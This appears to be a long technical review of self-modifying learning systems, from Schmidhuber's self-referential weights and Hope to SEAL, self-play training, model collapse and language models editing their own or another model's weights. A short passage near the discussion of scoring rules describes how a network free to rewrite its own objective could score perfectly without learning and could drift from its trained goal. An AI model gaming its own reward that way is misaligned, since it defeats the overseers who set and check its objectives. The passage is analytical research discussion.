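The function g is close to 1 for a matching address and close to 0 for any other, so the network can change roughly one weight at a time. Other input units receive the network's errors. The connections that lead to the address units also have addresses, so the network can change the weights that control its changes.

Gradient descent sets only the weights the network starts each sequence with. It favours starting weights that lead the network to change itself in ways that reduce the total error. The design was purely theoretical, and Schmidhuber acknowledged that the computation per step grows a little faster than the square of the number of connections. For 1,000 connections, that is roughly 10 million operations. He also expected training to get stuck often in poor solutions.

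### A matrix that rewrites itself

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, replaced the addresses with keys and queries, as in attention. At each step, the matrix W computes four things from the input and then uses three of them to rewrite itself:

output, key, query, β = W φ(input)

old value = W φ(key)

new value = W φ(query)

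new W = W + σ(β) × (new value − old value) φ(key)ᵀ

Here φ is a softmax, and σ maps β to a learning rate between 0 and 1. The outputs of a softmax are positive and add up to 1, so multiplying W by the softmax of the key or the query gives a weighted average of W's columns. The update, a form of the "delta rule", moves what W returns for the key towards what it returns for the query.

Suppose W has only two columns, and φ selects the column with the larger number instead of blending them. The input selects column 1, which contains a key of (0, 1), a query of (1, 0) and a β of 0. The key selects column 2, and the query selects column 1. Since σ(0) is 0.5, column 2 moves halfway towards column 1.

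| Part of the matrix | Column 1 | Column 2 before | Column 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Key | 0, 1 | 4, 0 | 2, 0.5 |
| Query | 1, 0 | 0, 3 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| β | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The first update changes both what the matrix computes and how it learns. If the next input picks column 2, the output is 4 instead of 6, and the learning rate is σ(2) = 0.88 instead of σ(4) = 0.98. This second step moves column 1 towards column 2 and raises column 1's output from 2 to 3.76. Without the first update, the same step would have raised it to 5.93.

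Nothing in these formulas measures whether an output was correct. The matrix receives correct labels only as part of its input, and ordinary training has to find a starting matrix that makes good use of them. The starting values of W are the only numbers in the layer that gradient descent adjusts. (The full version has four learning rates, one for each part of the matrix.)

### Does it help to change the changer?

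The most useful baseline is DeltaNet, a fast weight programmer that has a similar update rule but keeps its slow weights fixed. Irie and colleagues first tested both models on classifying pictures into five categories after seeing one or five labelled examples of each. They then joined two such tasks into one stream that switched without warning from handwritten characters in the Omniglot collection to photographs from Mini-ImageNet. Finally, they trained agents on six video games at once and tested them on new levels.

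| Test | DeltaNet | Self-referential matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, one example each | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Mini-ImageNet, one example each | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, five examples each | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Mini-ImageNet after the switch | 50.4% | 53.3% |
| Six games, new levels (normalised score) | 18.6 | 20.0 |

Self-reference made little difference on a single task. HyperTransformer, a method designed to learn from a few images, outscored both networks on Mini-ImageNet, with 53.8% and 67.1%. The gain after the switch is more interesting, because a network that can change how it adapts should have an advantage when the task changes.

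The game results are harder to interpret. A version of the matrix that couldn't modify itself scored 15.3, so changing weights during play seems to have helped. But the standard deviations were about 1.7 to 1.8, larger than the gap between DeltaNet and the self-referential matrix, and DeltaNet was slightly ahead on the training levels. The learning rates the matrix produced in these games stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, so it was not changing its own rule dramatically.

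The weight changes needed time to build up. When Irie and colleagues reset them at fixed intervals instead of at the end of each game episode, the score on new levels fell to 16.1.

Irie, Róbert Csordás and Schmidhuber later trained self-referential networks to learn a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones. Their method, Automated Continual Learning, includes accuracy on both the current task and earlier tasks in the outer loop's loss, so gradient descent favours starting weights whose self-made changes preserve old skills. The networks learned how to avoid forgetting, a goal the researchers had set through the loss. On Split-MNIST, a small benchmark that presents handwritten digits as a series of tasks, the learned algorithms beat hand-designed ones that also kept no old examples.

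### Nested Learning and Hope

*Nested Learning*, from a group mostly at Google, brings self-modifying layers to language models. It sorts the parts of a model by update frequency, the number of times a part changes per unit of time. In an ordinary transformer, the feed-forward weights have a frequency of zero after training, and the paper assigns attention an infinite frequency because it responds afresh to every token. The paper's design, Hope, adds parts that change at frequencies between these two.

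One half of Hope is a chain of feed-forward blocks called a continuum memory system. Each block saves up its gradient steps and applies them together at the end of a chunk of text. If one block has chunks of 1,000 tokens and another has chunks of 10,000, the first changes ten times as often. Knowledge that the fast block overwrites may remain in the slow one.

The other half is the self-modifying part. Besides a main memory that produces the output, it has separate memories that produce the key, the value, the learning rate η, and a retention factor α that controls how quickly old contents fade. All of them change as the model reads. Each memory, M, also generates its own target by processing the value. When the memories are simple matrices, the update is

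target = M × value

new M = M(αI − η key keyᵀ) − η(M × key − target) keyᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The first part of the formula fades the memory and weakens what it already returns for this key. The second moves its response towards the target.

A memory that generates its own targets can run out of control. Suppose all the quantities are single numbers, the key is always 1, α is 0.9 and η is 0.2. The formula then simplifies to

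new M = M × (0.5 + 0.2 × value)

A value of 4 multiplies every memory by 1.3, including the memory that produces the value. If the same token comes again, the value is therefore 5.2 and the multiplier is 1.54. The third time, the multiplier is 2.10.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *VisionHOPE* when they adapted the design to images. Training broke down early unless they capped the step size. They prove that combining this cap with a second limit keeps the memories from growing in overall size. People wrote the formulas for both limits, and the memories cannot change them.

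### How well does Hope work?

*Nested Learning* compares models with 1.3 billion weights after training on 100 billion tokens. Titans, an earlier design, also trains its memory as it reads, but without the self-generated targets.

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on reasoning and language tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 17.92 | 53.4% |
| Titans | 15.60 | 56.8% |
| Hope | 14.39 | 58.0% |

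The transformer was still better at recalling details from the prompt. On one recall benchmark, FDA, it scored 67.3 and Hope scored 41.9. Hope did better on tasks that require tracking a changing state, such as determining whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. On several of these tasks, Hope scored 100% and the transformer scored 0%. Irie and colleagues' matrix also scored 100% on them, but it has to process its training text one step at a time, while Hope can process much of it in parallel.

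The researchers disabled parts of Hope one at a time to see which ones matter. Perplexity rose from 12.24 to 13.04 without the continuum memory system, to 13.77 with the weights that produce the keys fixed, and to 13.90 with the weights that produce the values fixed. So the self-modifying part does appear to help with language modelling.

VisionHOPE tests the learned update rule more directly. In each version below, the main memory could still change while the network processed a picture, but Peng and colleagues fixed some of the memories that control those changes.

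| Memories fixed while processing a picture | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None | 82.3% |
| Learning rate and retention | 82.0% |
| Key and value | 81.9% |
| All four | 81.7% |

Letting the update rule change therefore improved the result by about 0.6 percentage points. That gain is useful, since rival designs in the field often differ by less, but it is modest for a change that makes a network self-modifying.

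Hope's best-known results are about forgetting, and they are weaker evidence for self-modification. In one experiment, models used material in the prompt to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very little text available. When learning both in sequence, an ordinary model lost most of its gains, while a version of Hope with three extra memory levels lost very little. But the researchers built that version from an existing transformer, with ordinary attention in place of the self-modifying part. The experiment therefore supports updating different blocks at different speeds, but doesn't test whether a memory should generate its own targets. *Nested Learning* also says that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general.

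Independent replications are small. In *HOPE*, the developer smallhours19 describes a reproduction with 30.6 million weights, about a fortieth the size of the larger model in the table, and notes that no official code or weights exist. The model could recall strings planted earlier in a text, so the mechanism runs and stores something, but the developer had to add stabilising measures that the original paper doesn't mention. *Nested Learning Reproduction*, an open-source software package, copies the update rules but explicitly does not aim to match the full-scale results. Neither reproduction shows whether Hope beats a transformer at the sizes Google tested. VisionHOPE, from an outside group, is better evidence that the design is useful, though for images rather than language.

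### Sleep and dreaming

Hope's self-modifying memories return to their trained values at the start of each new context, so they lose what they learned in the previous one. Behrouz and colleagues' "sleep" method is meant to make such learning last. It has two phases, consolidation and dreaming. They first made a version of the method public in September 2025.

Consolidation happens whenever one of the faster blocks is due for an update:

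1. The program computes the fast block's new weights but doesn't install them yet.
2. It activates a small set of additional weights in the next slower block.
3. It trains only those additional weights, so that the model with the pending update behaves like the model before it.
4. It installs the update and clears any additional weights that earlier sleeps had left in the fast block.

In step 3, the old version of the model acts as the teacher. The new version learns to match the teacher's probabilities, and training also rewards it for continuing the teacher's texts with similar meaning and wording. The older weights in the slow block stay fixed, so the transfer can't overwrite them.

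In the dreaming phase, the model reads a passage and writes synthetic training texts about it. Each layer also switches on a random group of weights, which is meant to bring in unrelated knowledge. The program uses the texts' gradients to select the most promising ones, adds a few others at random, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each. A text gets a reward of 1 if its copy's test score improves and 0 if not. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write texts like the successful ones.

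This phase builds on SEAL, an earlier method for training models on data they write themselves. Behrouz and colleagues compared the two by asking models questions about passages they had trained on but could no longer see.

| Method | Accuracy after one passage | Accuracy after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
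| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep with four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning comes from dreaming, and SEAL had already achieved much of it. Consolidation alone seems more useful for mathematics. It raised an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model's score on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, from 73.8 to 79.2. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, reached 76.4. Sleep solved 80% of abstract puzzles and SEAL solved 72.5%, but the test used only eight puzzles, chosen after the researchers had removed those unsolvable under standard settings.

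Behrouz and colleagues write that dreaming lets models "recursively improve themselves". The claim has some basis, because the training changes how the model writes data for its later updates. But the scores show only that dreaming beat other methods. To demonstrate recursive improvement, the researchers would need to show that one round of dreaming makes the next more productive.

### Rules that one network learns and another uses

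An outer search can also produce an update rule for a different network. In 2016, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to act as an optimizer. It received the slopes of another network's loss and returned changes to that network's weights. The outer search adjusted the optimizer so that the other network's loss fell faster.

The one-weight example from earlier shows the appeal and the risk of learning an update rule. An outer search for the best learning rate on the loss (w − 3)² would find 0.5, which reaches the answer in one step. On the steeper loss 4(w − 3)², the same rate multiplies the error by −3 at each step, so an error of 3 becomes −9, then 27. A learned optimizer is far more flexible than a single learning rate, but it can also fail on problems unlike those it was trained on.

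In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers reported in *Nature* that they had discovered a reinforcement learning rule in a similar way. Many agents played many games, and a shared network gave each agent targets for its actions and predictions. The outer loop adjusted this network to increase the agents' rewards. The resulting rule beat all existing ones on a standard set of Atari games and outperformed several leading algorithms on benchmarks not used in the search.

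This is strong evidence that machines can find better learning rules than people have designed, but not that the agents modify themselves. When an agent uses the finished rule to learn a new game, its weights change and the rule stays fixed.

### Does "self-modifying" fit?

| Case | What changes | Who selects it | Does it last? | Alters later learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irie and colleagues' matrix | Every weight in the layer | The matrix, within a fixed formula | Until the sequence or game episode ends | Yes, until then |
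| Hope's self-modifying memories | The memories, including those that control updates | The memories, within a fixed formula | Until the context ends | Yes, until then |
| Sleep | Stored weights | The model writes the dreams, and fixed rules and rewards select among them | Yes | Yes, through later dreams |
| DeepMind's discovered rule, in use | An agent's weights | The discovered rule | Yes | Only the starting point |

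In the first two cases, the learning rates and targets depend on weights that earlier updates have changed, so these systems come closer to rewriting their own learning procedures than any of the test-time-training systems did. But the changes disappear when the current input ends, and self-modification requires a lasting change.

Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* describes Hope as having "infinite, looped learning levels". That is true only in the sense that each update affects the next indefinitely. The model has a finite set of memories, and the same formula updates all of them. An outer loop sets their starting values by gradient descent on next-word loss. People chose that loss, the formula and the chunk sizes.

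In *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* (1993), Schmidhuber had already suggested how to remove some of this dependence. He considered it a major weakness of his design that it throws away the self-modified weights after each sequence. The system could instead test its final weights against the best earlier version and keep whichever did better, so that useful changes would carry over to the next sequence. He would have preferred a system that also worked out for itself how to divide a continuous stream of experience into training sequences.

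In their 2022 work on self-referential meta-learning, Kirsch and Schmidhuber removed the outer gradient descent. Their networks modified themselves, and the program gave more computing time to the versions that scored higher. This was enough for the networks to improve on simple control problems, which are much easier than training a language model.

A rule for keeping the better version still needs a definition of "better", and in all of these systems people supply that definition. Schmidhuber thought this was unavoidable: "There is no way of making everything adaptive." A network that could freely rewrite its own scoring rule could get a perfect score by changing the rule instead of learning anything. Even a fixed scoring rule doesn't guarantee good behaviour if nothing checks the network against it. Irie and colleagues warn that, in the long run, a matrix's changes to itself may stop serving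 the objective it was trained on. Resetting the matrix after every episode limits this drift, but a system that kept its changes would lose that protection.

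## Can a language model choose its own training data and settings?

Hope and the matrix from Irie and colleagues compute their updates as numbers inside the network. A language model can also affect its weights through ordinary text. If it writes training examples and a program fine-tunes it on them, those examples shape the update.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, the best-known system of this kind. The model writes a "self-edit", which can contain training data, settings for the update, or both. An inner loop fine-tunes the model using the self-edit. An outer loop tests whether the update helped and trains the model to write more self-edits like those that helped.

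### One passage through both loops

One example is a passage about Amazonian tribes that map their land to protect it from commercial interests. It says that the Trio tribe of southern Suriname uses handheld GPS devices. The model is Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion weights.

1. The program shows the model the passage and asks for a list of its implications. The model writes five different lists.
2. For each list, the program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on the passage and the list, using the ordinary next-word loss. It uses LoRA, a cheap method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.
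3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, such as which tribe uses GPS. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, marks the answers against reference answers.
4. The program tests each list three times with different random seeds and keeps the one with the highest average score.
5. When it has a best list for each of 50 passages, it fine-tunes the original model to write those lists in response to those passages.

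The copies that learned about the Trio tribe are not used again. Step 5 trains the model to write better study notes, and the next round starts from that improved model.

Before this training, the model's list for the Amazon passage had two items. The copy trained on that list answered one of three questions correctly and wrongly credited the GPS mapping to the Kayapo tribe. After two rounds of training, the list had ten items and the copy answered all three questions correctly. None of the ten items names the Trio tribe, the correct answer, so the copy probably learned the name from the passage itself.

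The program has to draw new self-edits from the current model in every round, because a self-edit that helps one version of the model may not help the next. Zweiger and colleagues tried two standard reinforcement learning algorithms and found them unstable, so they used a simpler method: keeping the best self-edits and training the model to imitate them.

### How much did the model learn?

The test used 974 questions about 200 passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. The researchers either updated the model on one passage at a time or trained it on all 200 in a single run.

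| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's lists | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's lists | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's lists | 47.0% | 43.8% |

In the much-discussed comparison with GPT-4.1, SEAL leads on single passages by about seven questions out of 974. Its larger lead on 200 passages is in doubt because SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), a short web summary, gives 58.2% for SEAL and 59.4% for GPT-4.1's data, possibly from a later version of the paper. GPT-4.1 also worked from a prompt alone, with no training in writing lists for Qwen to learn from.

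The wording of the prompt turned out to matter a great deal.

| What the prompt asks for | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| A long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| Several rewrites of the passage | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

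Asking for a "long list" instead of a "list" raised accuracy by 9.6 points, more than two rounds of reinforcement learning did with the original prompt. Those two rounds improved accuracy with all five prompts, by 2.5 to 11.4 points, but with three of them the second round added less than a point or slightly lowered accuracy. SEAL improves the process that produces its updates, which most systems in the earlier sections don't do, but two rounds with shrinking gains are not evidence that the improvement would continue.

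### Choosing settings for puzzles

The second experiment used puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which a solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with about 1 billion weights.

Here the model chose settings instead of writing training examples. It set four switches that controlled ready-made functions for creating extra examples, for instance by rotating or flipping the grids. It also chose the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and whether the loss covered every token or only the answer. The program then fine-tuned a copy of the model with these settings and checked whether the copy solved the puzzle.

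Zweiger and colleagues trained the model on 11 puzzles, in 15 forms each, and tested it on 8 others, in 5 forms each.

| Method | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no update | 0% |
| Forms filled in by the untrained model | 20% |
| Forms filled in by SEAL | 72.5% |
| Settings chosen by people | 100% |

The jump from 20% to 72.5% is an increase from 8 to 29 successes out of 40. The human-chosen settings reached 100% partly because the researchers had selected puzzles that were solvable with good settings. But the same human-chosen settings worked for every puzzle, so SEAL may have learned little more than a good default. To show that a model can fit its settings to the task, researchers would need to test it on puzzles that require different settings.

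### Which choices did the model make?

| Choice | Facts experiment | Puzzle experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The model, following a fixed prompt | Fixed functions that the model switches on or off |
| Learning rate | Researchers (0.001) | The model |
| Passes through the data | Researchers (10) | The model |
| Tokens that count towards the loss | Researchers | The model |
| Update rule and which weights can change | Researchers | Researchers |
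| Test questions and reward | Researchers | Researchers |

The model wrote its own data in one experiment and chose its own settings in the other. Popular accounts tend to conflate the two. VentureBeat's *Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL* quotes a marketer who wrote that MIT had built an AI that can "rewrite its own code". SEAL produces text that a human-written program uses to train the model, but it does not rewrite any code.

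SEAL still does well on the four tests. Its weights change, the model writes the candidate changes, and the outer loop's updates last and affect how the model learns from later passages. The model and the researchers share the selection, because the model proposes self-edits and the researchers' questions determine which ones it learns to imitate. Zweiger and colleagues point out that a separate teacher model could write the edits instead. The student might learn just as much, but it would no longer be modifying itself.

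### Cost and forgetting

Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the program fine-tunes a model and then tests it with questions. A round of the facts experiment needs 750 of these tests (50 passages, 5 lists per passage, 3 runs per list), which took about six hours on two H100 processors. In ordinary reinforcement learning, computing a reward may take only one run of a scoring model or a comparison with the right answer.

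In most of the experiments, the researchers started each passage with a fresh copy of the model. To test the effect of repeated edits, they also applied eight in a row and, after each one, retested the model on all the earlier passages. Accuracy on those passages declined gradually but did not collapse completely. SEAL's reward doesn't measure whether the model retains old knowledge, so training does nothing to discourage this forgetting. *PAPER2LLM++* (2026), which studies how models can learn from a stream of scientific papers, also describes SEAL's protection against forgetting as limited.

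SEAL also needs questions and reference answers for every training passage, which most text lacks. Zweiger and colleagues suggest letting the model write its own questions while it can still see the passage. Zweiger told MIT News, in *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, that fully deployed self-adapting models are "still far off".

### Letting the model write the whole strategy

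In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let a model, Qwen3-8B, choose both its training data and its main update settings. The model first wrote a strategy, which contained these settings and an instruction for producing training text. It then followed its own instruction for each passage. The update rule was still next-word prediction. In each round, the model wrote five strategies and tried each three times on 50 passages. One version could also consult an archive of the best and worst strategies so far.

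The best human-written prompt, which asks for rewrites, reached 50.3%. The model's own strategies peaked at 45.1% with the archive, even though the researchers had put two of the best human-written prompts from SEAL in it. Without the archive, its strategies did about as well as the weaker human prompt, which asks for implications. These scores aren't comparable with SEAL's because Cheong and colleagues left the original passage out of the training data.

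In both versions, the strategies soon became very similar to one another. The archive helped for a while but may have sped up this convergence, since every new strategy drew on the same few examples. Cheong and colleagues think the system may need an explicit reward for novelty.

The dreaming method of Behrouz and colleagues uses fixed rules to improve on SEAL. Selecting texts by their gradients and mixing in random groups of weights each added 0.9 to 1.8 points.

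In both direct comparisons, people chose better settings or strategies than the model did. But these models had only 1 to 8 billion weights and are far weaker than today's leading ones. According to VentureBeat, the revised SEAL paper found that larger models are better at adapting themselves.

Training data can control a model's weights very precisely. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to write examples that would push another model's weights towards a chosen target. Ordinary fine-tuning on those examples was enough to embed a QR code in the weights of the model's output layer. But the method uses gradients of gradients to compute how each example affects the finished model, and a model that simply writes text about a passage doesn't have that information.

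### Other ways to train on a model's own output

SEAL rewards a model for writing text that improves its next version. Most related methods reward the model's answers instead. They differ mainly in where the problems come from and what checks the solutions.

**STaR**, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives a model problems with known answers. The model writes out its reasoning, and the program keeps the attempts that reach the right answer and fine-tunes the model on them. When the model fails, it gets the answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. On a test of common-sense questions, a model trained with STaR scored about as well as one 30 times its size that had been fine-tuned only on the answers.

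**Self-rewarding models** also judge their own responses. In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write several responses to each request and grade them, then trained it to prefer the higher-graded ones. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a chat benchmark rose from 9.9% in the first version to 20.4% in the third. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a variant in which the current model produces both the responses and the reward, which is the probability it assigns to each response.

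**Majority-vote rewards** require problems but no answer key. The model attempts each problem many times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct. In 2025, Yuxin Zuo and colleagues used this method to more than double a 7-billion-weight model's score on a school mathematics competition.

**Self-set tasks** remove the need for people to supply problems as well. As *CompassPlay* (2026) explains, a proposer creates problems, a solver attempts them, and a verifier checks the answers. One model can be both proposer and solver. In Absolute Zero (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues used one model this way on coding problems and checked its answers by running the code. It outscored comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems selected by people.

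| Method | Who sets the problems | What checks the output |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | People | Reference answers |
| Self-rewarding models | Mostly people | The model |
| Majority vote | People | Agreement among the model's answers |
| Self-set tasks | The model | Usually a program |
| SEAL | People | Reference answers, after an update |

A verifier can confirm that a solution is right but not that the problem was worth solving. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) deals with this by multiplying two scores to set each problem's reward. One is 1 minus the fraction of attempts that succeed, which favours hard problems that the solver can still sometimes solve. The other comes from a guide model that checks whether the problem is clear and related to one the solver has failed. If a quarter of attempts succeed and the guide gives 0.8, the reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The researchers also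 read generated problems, looked for flaws, and revised the guide's instructions to give problems with those flaws lower scores.

Other systems reward the proposer for how much the solver learns, as SEAL does. *GASP* (2026) describes one called SOAR, in which a teacher model writes questions and earns a reward when its student improves on a set of hard mathematics problems. The teacher gets almost no signal if the problems are so hard that the student never improves. Each reward also requires a training run. CompassPlay avoids these runs by comparing gradients. It rewards a problem if training on it would move the weights in a direction that also helps on a fixed set of outside problems. In *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), the model invents a series of practice problems to help it solve a single hard one.

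### Why a closed loop runs out

A model can improve by training on its own answers only if something separates the good ones from the bad. If the model does the sorting itself, it has to be better at judging answers than at producing them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right, 40 are obviously wrong and 10 are wrong but convincing. It then judges them and keeps 90% of the right answers, 90% of the convincing wrong ones and 10% of the obviously wrong ones. That leaves 45 right answers out of 58, or 78%. If training on these makes the model answer in the same proportions, a second round of judging raises the share of right answers to 83%.

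Accuracy stops rising there because the filter keeps right answers and convincing mistakes at the same rate, so their ratio stays at 5 to 1 however many rounds follow. The loop has removed the mistakes the model could recognise, and only a better judge could remove the others. If the model had kept every kind of answer at the same rate, accuracy would have stayed at 50%.

Majority voting has the same weakness. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time, a vote over many attempts will usually pick the right one, and training will make the model more reliable. If it gives the wrong answer 60% of the time instead, the vote will usually pick that answer and training will reinforce it. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues found in 2025 that majority-vote training worked well at first, but with longer training models learned to agree on wrong answers.

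The limit on self-improvement can change. Yuda Song and colleagues, who formalised the gap, found that one measure of it grows with the amount of computation used in pretraining, so stronger models may have more room to improve themselves. Training might also improve a model's judgment, not only its answers. Zweiger and colleagues still consider self-judging methods fundamentally limited by the model's current ability to evaluate, which is one reason SEAL uses outside text for training and reference answers for testing.

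### Model collapse

A language model can get worse if it is repeatedly trained on its own unfiltered output. Suppose a fact appears in 1% of the texts a model writes. A sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of leaving it out entirely. If it does, a new model trained only on that sample would be very unlikely to include the fact in the texts used to train its successor. Over many generations, common material replaces rare material.

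Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this "model collapse" in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia text, had it write a new training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The later models made more and more errors, and one continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each generation's training set, performance declined much less.

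Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued the same year that the damage comes from throwing the old data away. In the simple regression problem they studied, if each generation's data replaces the previous data, the error due to noise grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is ten times as large. If the new data is added to the old instead, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its original size. They found the same pattern in experiments with small language models.

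This is good evidence against the claim that synthetic data must ruin future models, since developers don't need to delete their real data. It is less informative about self-improvement, because an error 1.64 times as large is still an increase. Mixing in real data prevents a collapse, but a model needs a new source of information to improve.

A single round of training on a model's own raw output seems fairly harmless. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) trained base models on their own samples for up to 40 passes. Some models improved modestly on comprehension tests, but training on ordinary text often worked as well or better.

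Developers can also base synthetic text on real documents. The system in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) uses a generator to rewrite real texts and rewards it for good writing, faithfulness to the source and usefulness to the model being trained. When that model stops improving, the system retrains the generator to target what the model hasn't yet learned.

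*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pretrains a model with no natural data. The system searches for computer programs whose output makes useful training material, and the model learns to predict that output. As the researchers used more computation, the model's loss on natural data fell predictably, even though it had never trained on any.

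The model learns from the results of running each program, not from its own unchecked guesses, so the answers it trains on are correct even when its predictions are wrong. Absolute Zero likewise runs code to check whether a solution works. A loop like this can continue well beyond the point where the model could judge the answers itself. It works only where a computer can supply the answer, which rules out facts such as which Surinamese tribe maps its land with GPS.

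## Can a language model rewrite its own weights without training?

SEAL has a model write study notes, then uses gradient descent to update the model's weights based on those notes. In direct weight editing, a language model inspects a network, works out which weights to change, and writes code that overwrites them, without using gradient descent.

The best-known experiment had one model edit another. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a Python session containing the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, and asked it to make the small model better at mathematics. Astra could run the small model up to 50 times but could not train it. Astra changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total.

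| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The last row explains most of the others. Qwen3.5-0.8B has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. In this mode it often repeats the same few lines until it reaches the limit of 32,768 tokens, and its developers warn users about this. Astra's edit stopped many of these loops, so the model could finish answers it was already able to work out.

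Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, but raised its mathematics score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) treats this as a fair control experiment showing that the Qwen edit removed an obstacle but did not add mathematical ability, as Takehi and colleagues themselves acknowledge.

### How to remove a direction from a weight matrix

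*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains the edit using the complete logs that Takehi and colleagues released. As a transformer processes a token, each layer adds its output to a list of numbers called the hidden state. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one text in each pair containing productive reasoning and the other a looping version of it. It ran the small model on all eight texts and averaged the hidden states for each kind. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction, u, in which the hidden state moves when the model loops.

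Astra then changed how much two of the layers write along u. For a weight matrix W, the edit is

new W = W − α u uᵀ W

Here uᵀW is the amount that each column of W writes along u, and α sets how much of it to subtract.

Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, −2), and u is (0.6, 0.8). The first column of W has a component of 0.6×2 + 0.8×1 = 2 along u, and the second has a component of 0.6×1 + 0.8×(−2) = −1. Multiplying u by each component gives the columns of u uᵀ W, which has the rows (1.2, −0.6) and (1.6, −0.8). The edit subtracts α times this matrix from W.

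| α | First row of new W | Second row of new W | Amounts along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1 | 1, −2 | 2, −1 |
| 0.05 | 1.94, 1.03 | 0.92, −1.96 | 1.9, −0.95 |
| 1 | 0.8, 1.6 | −0.6, −1.2 | 0, 0 |
| 6 | −5.2, 4.6 | −8.6, 2.8 | −10, 5 |

The edit multiplies each column's component along u by 1 − α. The columns' components perpendicular to u, along (−0.8, 0.6), remain −1 and −2 in every case.

Finding u took Astra 15 minutes. It then spent about 8 hours choosing α and the columns to edit, testing each version on practice problems.

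| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | About 9% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| Every column, α = 1 | 33% |
| Every column, α = 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

With α = 6, a column that had pushed the model towards looping pushes it five times as hard the other way.

This isn't self-modification, since Astra's own weights stayed the same.

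### A model that edits itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 access to its own weights and asked it to get better at competition mathematics without any training.

At the start of a session, the model answers 256 practice problems. The framework, which is the program that runs the session, tells the model how many answers were right, how many ran out of tokens, and how many of those ended in repetition. On each turn, the model writes a few sentences of reasoning and takes one of three actions:

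- **Run code.** The model writes Python that can read and replace its weights. The framework turns gradients off and refuses code that calls an optimizer. It supplies a helper function that computes W − α u uᵀ W.
- **Generate answers.** The framework runs the unedited weights, the edited weights or both on practice problems that the model picks.
- **Read hidden states.** The framework returns the network's internal activity on texts that the model picks.

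The model can run code 200 times and has 20 forward passes to share between generating answers and reading hidden states. It can't edit the input embedding, the final normalisation or the output layer, or simply multiply a whole matrix by one number.

When the model requests answers from both the edited and unedited versions, the framework runs a paired test, giving both versions the same problems and random seeds. For each problem, it subtracts the unedited version's share of right answers from the edited version's. It then averages these differences across problems. Suppose each version answers two problems four times each, and the edit raises the number of right answers from 1 to 3 on one problem and lowers it from 2 to 1 on the other. The differences are 0.5 and −0.25, so the average gain is 12.5 percentage points. The framework also reports a standard error, which here is 37.5 points,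 far too large to tell whether the edit helped.

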